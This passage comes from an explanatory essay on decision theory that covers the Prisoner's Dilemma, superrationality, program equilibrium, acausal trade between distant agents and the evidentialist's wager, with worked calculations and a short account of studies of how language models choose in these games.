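The difference is 1/(n + 1). With a million at stake against a thousand, cooperating has the higher V when the difference is above 0.001, which holds until Alice has seen about a thousand people. With a prize of 3 and a bonus of 1, the difference must be above 1/3, so n must be below 2. Under this model, V and U hardly ever conflict for strangers facing moderate stakes.

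Neal also compares how defectors and cooperators do. If employers pair up embezzlers at random from one population, the defectors come out $1,000 ahead on average, because both groups meet the same mixture of partners. So the "why aren't you rich?" argument favors defecting here.

Cooperators can do better if there are several groups and people always meet partners from their own. Suppose there are two equally large groups, and that 90 per cent of people cooperate in one and 10 per cent in the other. With the payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0, the averages are:

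| | Mostly cooperative group | Mostly defecting group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 2.70 | 0.30 | 2.46 |
| Defectors | 3.70 | 1.30 | 1.54 |

Defectors score 1 point more than cooperators within each group, but cooperators do better overall because most of them are in the group with cooperative partners. The last column gives your V for each act when you don't know your group, which is higher for cooperating. Neal says you should still defect, since you can't change which group you are in. The group plays the same role here as the gene does in the smoker's case.

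Ahmed argues, in a passage Neal quotes, that the tickle defence may fail here, even with an inclination to defect as the tickle. The players may share a way of deliberating whose result is partly a matter of chance. Alice could then know all her beliefs, desires and inclinations and still have to finish deliberating to find out what she will decide, so her decision would remain evidence about Sue's.

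Neal suspects that much of the unease about defecting is moral. The story requires two people who are indifferent to each other, which words like "cooperate" and "defect" make easy to forget. But suppose you value the other player's payoff half as much as your own. If she cooperates, cooperating is worth 4.5 to you and defecting is worth 4. If she defects, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1.5. Under causal decision theory, you should then cooperate even if your choices are uncorrelated.

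Neal's most effective example against counting likeness as a reason is an election. You are a conscientious supporter of the liberal candidate, but most conscientious people are conservatives. You think your decision whether to vote is evidence of what other conscientious people will do, but not of what anyone else will do. Voting is then bad news, because it suggests a high turnout among your opponents, and V is higher for staying at home even if voting takes no effort. Causal decision theory may also recommend that a selfish voter stay at home, but only because one vote is so unlikely to change the result that it isn't worth the trouble. Neal finds the evidentialist's reason bizarre, and it is certainly harder to accept than her reason for cooperating, which helps to justify something most of us already approve of.

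### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defended cooperation in his Scientific American column in 1983. He imagined *superrational* players, who reason flawlessly and know that the others do too. Because they all face the same problem, they all reach the same answer, so either everyone cooperates or everyone defects. Everyone prefers the first result, so Hofstadter concluded that superrational players cooperate.

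He tried a version of the dilemma on twenty friends. Each made one choice, which counted against each of the other nineteen. A pair of cooperators received $3 each and a pair of defectors $1 each, while a defector paired with a cooperator received $5 and left the cooperator with nothing. Fourteen defected and six cooperated. The totals were

- each defector: 6 × $5 + 13 × $1 = $43
- each cooperator: 5 × $3 = $15.

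If all twenty had cooperated, each would have received $57, and if all had defected, $19.

This informal trial with friends can't refute a claim about perfect reasoners, but it suggests that intelligent people who think about the same problem may not reach the same answer. Two of the friends picked at random had a 56 per cent chance of having made the same choice. At these payoffs, V is higher for cooperating only when r is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

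Suppose two rational players are sure to choose alike. Both will cooperate if cooperating is rational, and both will defect if defecting is rational. Both outcomes fit the assumption, so it doesn't favor cooperation. Hofstadter reaches cooperation by having each player choose as though she were picking one of the two matching outcomes for everyone, but a causal decision theorist denies that she has that power.

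The economist Ken Binmore calls the argument the "fallacy of the twins". He thinks that to find out what is rational, we have to look beyond the results in which both players do the same thing and ask what a player would get by departing from a proposed solution. A player who departs from mutual cooperation gains, so rational players won't both cooperate. They will still choose alike, because both will defect.

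Binmore's argument relies on dominance, which an evidentialist rejects, but shared rationality may not give her a reason to cooperate either. Suppose you are nearly certain that rational people defect and that the other player is rational. If you find yourself cooperating, you learn that you have made a mistake, but this is no evidence that the other player has made one too. The other player will almost certainly defect whatever you do, so V is close to 0 for cooperating and close to 1 for defecting. In the forum thread *How Does Newcomb's Paradox Relate to the Prisoner's Dilemma?*, thefuturism reports a similar objection by Binmore to Lewis. Newcomb's predictor has to foresee the chooser's decision even when it is irrational, but a partner who is merely rational doesn't match your mistakes.

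Shared rationality does provide evidence if you don't yet know what rationality requires. Suppose you think it equally likely to require cooperating or defecting, and that you and the other player each have a 90 per cent chance of getting the answer right. Your conclusion is then evidence of the right answer, and so of her conclusion. The probability that you both reach the same conclusion is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and V favours cooperating. But in that position you aren't one of Hofstadter's flawless reasoners, and you would lose your reason to cooperate if a sound argument convinced you that rational people defect.

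Lewis mentions in a footnote that partners may also be alike because they are prone to the same kinds of irrationality. This is a better basis for the evidentialist's argument, since a partner who shares your faults as well as your reasoning will probably make a mistake when you do.

### Exact copies

In the limiting case, the other player is a copy who is bound to act as you do. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* argues that you do better by cooperating with such an opponent, and that causal decision theory goes wrong by holding one player's act fixed while varying the other's. It also favors cooperating with an opponent who matches you 90 per cent of the time. With the payoffs above, V is then 2.7 for cooperating and 1.3 for defecting.

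Lewis would answer that if you had defected, the copy would still have cooperated, so you would have gained 1. As with the infallible predictor, this answer works only if the copy could act differently from you.

Leslie (1991) says that you "quasi-cause" whatever an exact double who can't differ from you does. You don't really cause it, but he thinks quasi-causing ensures the outcome just as well, and he complains that Lewis did not accept the force of his own points. How far quasi-causing differs from causing depends on what we count as a cause, and *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses the twins to illustrate subtleties in that definition. Functional decision theory recommends cooperating with a twin because both acts are outputs of one decision function, though Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that other theories could already recommend this.

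Spohn's *Dependency Equilibria* also tries to allow for such cooperation within game theory. In an ordinary equilibrium, each player's act is the best response to what the other does, and only mutual defection qualifies. Spohn instead lets the players' acts depend on each other and evaluates each act by its expected payoff given that the player performs it. Mutual cooperation is then the best equilibrium for both. Spohn grants that these equilibria seem to conflict with our ideas about causation, so he extends his causal argument for one-boxing to the dilemma. If the state of mind behind your act is causally connected with the other player's act, you can count her cooperation among its effects. Twins who grew up together might have such a connection, unlike two strangers who happen to think alike.

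### What people do when they don't know

Shafir and Tversky compared people's choices in the dilemma when they knew the other player's move and when they didn't. Players earned 75 points each if both cooperated and 30 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 85 and the cooperator 25.

| What the participant knew | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| The other player had defected | 3% |
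| The other player had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing about the other player's move | 37% |

If people made the same choice they would have made after learning the answer, the last figure would lie between 3 and 16 per cent. Many participants therefore broke Savage's sure-thing principle.

Kindness can explain why 16 per cent repaid a cooperator at their own expense, but it can't easily explain why more than twice as many cooperated with someone who might have defected. Evidential reasoning could explain this, because until a player learns the other's move, V favours cooperating at these payoffs when r is above 60/105, or about 0.57. Shafir and Tversky preferred a different explanation. In *Thinking through uncertainty*, they suggest that people often fail to work through each way an uncertain situation might turn out. They interpret the one-boxing in their Newcomb experiment the same way.

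We can't tell from the rates alone which of these explanations is right. An evidentialist, who can call the participants sensible, and a causal decision theorist, who can call them confused, will both predict that cooperation falls when people learn what the other player did.

### When your choice does affect the other player

Causal decision theorists can recommend cooperating if one player's choice influences the other's. The most familiar way this happens is through repetition. Suppose your partner will cooperate until you defect, and then defect forever. If d is the chance of another round after each one, always cooperating brings you 3/(1 − d) on average, while defecting from now on brings you 4 + d/(1 − d). Cooperating is better when d is above 1/3. In *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, Schmidt-Petri (2004) applies the theory of repeated games to Newcomb's problem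 and concludes that one should take both boxes if the problem occurs once, and one box if it recurs indefinitely. A causal decision theorist can accept taking one box in the repeated case only if doing so now makes later predictions more favourable.

Influence is also possible in a single round if the players can read each other's plans. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that makes her move for her. Each program receives the other's text as input before it acts. One program cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. J. V. Howard had shown in 1988 how to write a BASIC program that recognises copies of itself and cooperates with them.

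The table gives your payoff from submitting Match or one of two simpler programs.

| Your program | The other player submits Match | Hers always defects | Hers always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Always cooperates | 0 | 0 | 3 |

If the other player submits Match, you get 3 by submitting it too. Any other program would make hers defect, and you would get at most 1. So when both players submit Match, both programs cooperate and neither player can gain by changing her program alone. Against any of these three programs, Match never does worse than always defecting, so you can choose it without being confident that the other player will.

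The reason for submitting Match is causal, although it resembles Hofstadter's reasoning in that the programs cooperate when they are alike. The other program reads yours and would respond differently to a different text. U is therefore higher for submitting Match than for submitting a program that always defects, as long as there is some chance that the other player submits Match. In the twins' case, neither player's choice affects the other's.

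The arrangement is fragile because the players have to submit exactly the same text. Two programs that work in the same way but differ by a comma will defect against each other. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because if both players submit programs that always defect, neither can gain by switching alone.

The causal reason also belongs to the person who chooses the program. If the player is herself a program, and the other player's program has already read her text, she is in the position of the chooser on Wednesday, after the predictor has examined her. Her move can no longer affect what the other program read, so under causal decision theory she should defect if she can.

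## Cooperation without any causal link

In Tennenholtz's games, each program reads the other, so a player's choice of program can change what the other program does. Some writers claim that even agents who can never affect, observe or contact each other have reason to help each other.

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) argues that agents can cooperate without any causal link if they reason alike. He thinks the universe probably contains a vast number of civilisations too far apart to exchange signals, and that some of their inhabitants reason much as we do. If we act on their values as well as our own, that is evidence that they act on ours. In *acausal trade*, a related idea, the agents need not be alike. Each models the other and helps only if it predicts help in return.

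You can benefit someone you can never reach by doing something she would want done. Oesterheld imagines an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 to her, or she can create a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to distant agents who care about such things. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art lives among plenty of it, but also among a great deal of suffering that she could easily relieve. Each can do more for the other's values than for her own. The idea applies only to agents who care about what happens in places they will never see.

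### A gift that costs 1 and is worth 3

Suppose that giving costs you 1 and is worth 3 to a distant agent, who faces the same choice about you. Let d be the amount by which your giving raises your credence that she gives:

d = P(she gives | you give) − P(she gives | you keep).

Then

V(give) − V(keep) = 3 × d − 1,

so V favours giving when d is above 1/3. For U, let c be your credence that she gives. Nothing you do reaches her, so c is the same for both acts:

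U(give) − U(keep) = (3 × c − 1) − 3 × c = −1.

U is higher for keeping, however alike you and the other player are. Adding 1 to every payoff turns this game into the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1. A d of 1/3 corresponds to the earlier threshold of 2/3 for the probability that the players choose alike.

### Four grounds for giving

People who say distant agents should cooperate may have quite different reasons. In the table, s is your credence that you are a simulation the other agent is running to predict you.

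| Ground for giving | V | U | Premise that carries the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your giving is evidence that she gives | Give if d is above 1/3 | Keep | Such evidence is a reason to act |
| You and she run the same algorithm | Give | Keep | A different output here would mean a different output there |
| You may be her simulation of you | Give, if the simulation is accurate | Give if s is above 1/4 | You can't rule out being the simulation, and would care about the original |
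| You can commit yourself before she models you | Commit if this makes her gift likely enough | The same | Your commitment affects her model |

An agent who relies on evidence alone must consider how the other agent reasons as well as what she is like. Armstrong (2011) points out in *Anthropic decision theory* that cooperating with a distant causal decision theorist would be foolish, because she would not cooperate in return. Two evidentialists could cooperate if each thought they would probably reach the same decision.

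The agent you help can be different from the agent that helps you. Suppose A can benefit only B, B only C, and C only A. If all three reason alike, A's helping B is evidence that C will help A. Oesterheld adds in *Invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse wide* that the others don't need a way to check whether you helped, just as you don't need to check what an exact copy of yourself did.

If the other agent is an exact copy who is bound to choose as you do, d is 1 and the V of giving is higher by 2. Functional decision theory also recommends giving, as it did for twins. But if you care about art wherever it exists, so does your copy, and the two of you have nothing to exchange. Oesterheld therefore needs agents who share a way of deciding but have different goals, and he thinks this is possible because a decision theory can serve almost any goal. However, a decision function takes goals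 as part of its input, so agents with the same function but different goals need not choose alike, just as identical calculators given different sums need not show the same answer. The shared algorithm has to be more general, such as a policy of helping whenever the other side gains more than the helper loses, and it is much less obvious that distant agents share an algorithm of that kind.

The possibility of being a simulation can change what U recommends. If you are the simulation, your giving leads the other agent to give, which is worth 3 to the original. If you are the original, it costs 1. So, if you care about the original's payoff in both cases,

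U(give) − U(keep) = 3 × s − (1 − s) = 4 × s − 1.

This causal argument requires the other agent to know enough about you to simulate you in detail, which is a demanding assumption if that agent has never observed you.

A commitment also works causally, so it is hard to use at a distance. Oesterheld says that a causal decision theorist would commit herself to cooperating with copies made from her later self, but not with agents who already exist elsewhere. He finds one exception in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, according to which the universe constantly splits into branches containing near-copies of us. A commitment made today would carry over to the copies that split off afterwards. Armstrong describes another way one commitment could reach both agents. If they had a common ancestor, the ancestor would want both to be cooperators. This gives the ancestor a reason to shape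 his descendants, but a descendant who can still choose freely faces the original problem.

### What a trade needs besides resemblance

Armstrong (2019), in *"Fully" acausal trade*, describes acausal trade as two agents reaching a deal although they cannot interact causally and neither can punish the other for cheating. Alignment Forum's *Acausal trade* says that the agents cooperate because each knows the other can predict its behaviour very well, and compares the agents to Newcomb's predictor.

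Good prediction isn't enough, however. Suppose the other agent predicts your choice correctly with probability a, whichever choice you make. She gives with probability w if she predicts that you will give, and with probability v if she predicts that you will keep. Then

d = (2 × a − 1) × (w − v).

If she is right nine times in ten and gives exactly when she predicts a gift, d is 0.8 and giving has the higher V. If she is just as accurate but would always give or never give, whatever she predicts, w and v are equal and d is zero. With an accuracy of 0.9, d is above 1/3 only if the difference between w and v is more than about 0.42.

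She also needs a reason to make her act depend on her prediction of you, and her reason would be that your act depends on your prediction of her. So each of you must be able to predict the other. Even a brilliant predictor gains nothing from a partner who can't predict her, unless they are alike in some other way. LessWrong's *Acausal trade* adds that the weaker side must be able to do something worthwhile for the stronger one.

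Mutual prediction can be circular. Whether another person will cooperate depends on what she thinks you will do, which depends on what you think she will do. Oesterheld cites Barasz and others (2014), who show that two programs that know each other's source code can sometimes avoid this circularity and cooperate. He thinks people should rely on resemblance instead, since it doesn't require them to model each other explicitly.

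Knowing too much about the other agent can also remove the reason to cooperate. In Oesterheld's example, you and 19 others play a game by post. Cooperating gives every other player $2, and defecting gives you $5. V is higher for cooperating when 19 × $2 × d is above $5, or d is above about 0.13. You post a card saying that you will cooperate, but the postal worker, whose predictions are almost never wrong, tells you that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Your choice now gives you almost no further evidence about theirs, so V is higher for defecting. Every player hears similar news and most defect, although each would have received $38 if all had cooperated.

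An evidentialist who tries to trade by prediction faces the same difficulty. Once she has confidently predicted that you will give, her keeping is no longer evidence that you will keep, so she loses nothing by it. She is like an evidentialist who can see the million in a transparent box. To trade, she has to stick to a policy of returning predicted gifts even after she makes her prediction. Oesterheld recommends acting as one would have committed oneself to act before getting the information. This would make the trade possible, but returning the gift doesn't maximize V calculated with her current credences. Acausal trade therefore often requires both a willingness to count correlations and either an actual commitment or a theory closer to functional decision theory.

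### How strong can the correlation be?

Oesterheld doubts that correlations between people on Earth are usually strong enough to matter, partly because we have so much other evidence about each other. He thinks the number of distant agents makes up for weak correlations. If learning that you cooperate raises the probability that each of a billion agents cooperates by one percentage point, you should expect ten million more cooperators.

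But numbers increase the cost as well as the benefit. Suppose the universe contains a million other agents who share your goal and a million who have a different goal, and that every gift costs the giver's goal 1 and is worth 3 to the other goal. Your giving raises the probability that each agent with the other goal gives by x, and that each agent with your own goal gives by y. Then

V(give) − V(keep) = 3,000,000 × x − 1,000,000 × y − 1.

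Your own sacrifice hardly matters, so V favours giving when x is more than about a third of y. If x is 0.01 and y is 0.02, giving is ahead by 9,999. If x stays at 0.01 but y is 0.05, giving is behind by 20,001, because your choice would mainly be evidence that people like you are giving things away. However many agents there are, V favours giving only if your choice is correlated with the choices of agents who have different goals, and that correlation is not too much weaker than the one with agents who share your goals.

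Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, reaches a similar result in a more general model. The gain from the other side's cooperation and the loss from one's own side's cooperation both count in proportion to how common one thinks each kind of agent is. In one of his examples, each agent divides resources between two goals, and the benefit to a goal is the square root of what the agent invests in it. Let p be your credence that any other agent has the other goal, and suppose that those with the other goal think the same about agents like you. If everyone gives away a share z, the average benefit to your goal is

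(1 − p) × √(1 − z) + p × √z.

When p is one half, the best share to give is one half, and cooperation improves the outcome for your goal by 41 per cent. When p is one tenth, the best share is about 1 per cent and the gain is only 0.6 per cent. Treutlein calls this a "double decrease" because, as you become less confident that the other kind of agent exists, you expect less from them and give less to them. The gains shrink more slowly if extra resources lose their value faster.

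Your reasons for acting partly determine which agents belong in the calculation. Oesterheld notes that if you act only because of a particular consideration, your act is no evidence about agents who don't care about it. If you give because you accept the argument from correlation, your giving is no evidence about agents who have never heard of the argument or who reject it. He also imagines a player called Dennis who reasons that everyone should cooperate except people named Dennis. A player called Dana who reasoned the same way would conclude that everyone should cooperate except Dana, so Dennis's reasoning gives him no grounds to expect her help.

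When the other agent's situation differs from yours, it is harder to say what your act corresponds to. In another of Oesterheld's examples, three players who reason alike own different amounts of vanilla and strawberry cake and like the flavours in different proportions. Each may send cake to the others, but they can't discuss it. If you send one player a slice of strawberry, it is unclear whether you should expect vanilla from her, or how much, because many exchanges would leave everyone better off. Spohn defines a dependency equilibrium, in which the players' acts depend on one another. Treutlein proves that any improvement on what the agents would achieve by each pursuing their own goals can be such an equilibrium, so requiring an equilibrium doesn't settle which exchange to expect.

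Oesterheld proposes that everyone maximise the same weighted sum of all the agents' utilities. Treutlein accepts that they need a common sum to avoid wasting possible gains, but argues that some ways of choosing the weights could leave an agent worse off than having no agreement. He suggests that distant agents might independently settle on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains. An agent who uses it still has to believe that the others will find it natural too.

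Some distant agents might also tend to do the opposite of what you do. Oesterheld replies that opposition can't be the general rule in a large group. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C do the same thing. This is a good reason to expect that the average correlation isn't strongly negative, but it may still be too small to be useful.

Reflection can reduce the correlation further, as the tickle defence suggests. Suppose you initially put the probability that one distant agent gives at 0.7 if you give and 0.2 if you keep. Then you notice that you find the argument for giving persuasive, which is evidence about agents like you. The probabilities might now be 0.66 if you give and 0.62 if you keep. The V of giving was 0.5 higher than the V of keeping, and is now 0.88 lower. With a million agents on each side, the remaining difference of 0.04 could still be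 enough to give giving the higher V, but only if reflection hasn't left you much more correlated with agents who share your goal.

Copies of a computer program offer a clearer case of resemblance than distant civilisations do. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models how similar they were to the other player in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Six always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent, but GPT 5.4 mini defected throughout, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent and not at all at 100. The forum post *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* reports that a 2024 paper by Oesterheld and others found that models that did better on questions about decision theory were more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Kundu and colleagues report that Anthropic found a similar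 trend towards evidential decision theory in its 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7. Epoch AI describes a newer test, DTBench, which scores 407 questions with correct answers separately from 130 questions about attitudes. The models' attitudes are weak evidence about what is rational. A commenter on *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one boxing*, a 2025 post, suspected that models take one box partly because they learned from forum discussions, and two models in Kundu and colleagues' experiments responded to similarity scores that were random noise.

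### Choosing under doubt about the theories

Someone may think that causal decision theory is probably right without being certain of it. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Nozick proposed giving some weight to both theories. Let e be the weight on V and 1 − e the weight on U. In the case of a single distant agent, the weighted advantage of giving is

e × (3 × d − 1) − (1 − e) × 1 = 3 × d × e − 1.

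With equal weights, you should give only if d is above 2/3. If e is 1/3 or less, you should never give. We saw with Kment's weighted average that one-boxing in Newcomb's problem needs a weight on V of only about 0.001.

MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues explain in *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021) that Nozick thought both theories had real force, and that his weights measured how much force each had, not his credence in it. They instead consider someone who is unsure which theory is correct. They argue that if she is altruistic, she should usually follow evidential decision theory even if she thinks it is probably wrong.

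In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and the opaque box holds ten doses or none. Each dose saves a life, and the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time:

V(one box) = 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.9

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1.

One-boxing is 8.8 lives better on V, and two-boxing is 1 life better on U. If the agent gives evidential decision theory a credence of only 1 per cent, two-boxing has the larger weighted advantage, at 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 lives against 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 for one-boxing. One-boxing would come out ahead only if the stakes on V were more than 11.25 times as large.

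Now suppose that other agents face similar problems and that, if she takes one box, each of them is 1 per cent more likely to do so. Each adds 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives to the V of one-boxing and nothing to the U of either act. With more than 1,025 such agents, she should take one box. MacAskill and colleagues consider this a small number, given how many people may live in the future. The argument requires altruism, because a selfish agent doesn't gain when strangers far away find the cure.

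They support hedging between theories with another example. Suppose the transparent box is empty and the opaque one may hold a million dollars. U is the same for both acts, but V is much higher for taking one box. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of causal decision theory loses nothing by its standards if she takes one box, so it seems obvious that she should. They also imagine a book from the distant future that proves which theory is right. If ten lives may depend on the answer, it would be reckless not to pay $5 to read the book, although each theory recommends following its own advice and saving the $5.

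These examples show that uncertainty between the theories can matter, but the wager also requires us to compare the sizes of their stakes. MacAskill and colleagues argue that we can, because the theories agree about how good each outcome is and differ only in the probabilities they use. A life saved counts the same in U and V, so we can add the two together. The comparison is harder for someone unsure whether killing one person to save five is wrong, since rival moral theories may have no common unit.

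One can object that this choice of scale unfairly favours V, because correlated agents usually raise the stakes for V and never for U. One reply is a case in which correlation lowers the stakes for V. The transparent box holds $10,000 for charity, and the opaque box holds $20,000 or nothing. If you are the only one choosing, V is $9,600 higher for one-boxing than for taking both boxes. But suppose your evil twin makes the same choice with half the sums and gives his money to a cause that undoes your good work. The difference in V then falls to $4,800, while U is still $10,000 higher for taking both boxes.

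That shows the scale isn't biased in every case, but not that a causal decision theorist should accept it. On her view, the distant lives are not at stake in her choice, because the same people will live or die whatever she does. A common unit lets us compare the numbers 8.8 and 1, but it doesn't establish that equal differences in V and U matter equally to someone who is unsure which of the two matters. She might weigh the theories in some other way, or act on the one she finds most credible.

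MacAskill and colleagues admit that this last option, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, creates a serious problem. An agent who is unsure whether to hedge seems to need a further theory for handling that uncertainty, and then another for handling her uncertainty about that theory. They assume some solution exists.

An infinite universe creates another problem, because the number of lives saved may be infinite whatever she does. They suggest comparing what happens in larger and larger regions around her. One-boxing then wins given any nonzero credence in evidential decision theory, provided that correlated agents outnumber those who do the opposite in every large enough region. But this method can rank one world above another even when both contain the same people with the same welfare and differ only in where those people are, which is hard to accept.

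Even someone who accepts the wager may not have a reason to give to distant agents. In the universe with a million agents on each side, suppose she has a credence of 1 per cent in evidential decision theory. If x is 0.01 and y is 0.02, V adds about 100 to the weighted total for giving, far more than the 0.99 that U subtracts. If x is the same but y is 0.05, V subtracts about 200, and both theories recommend keeping. The large numbers make the evidential theory decisive, but its recommendation depends on how two small correlations compare, and nobody knows how to measure them.
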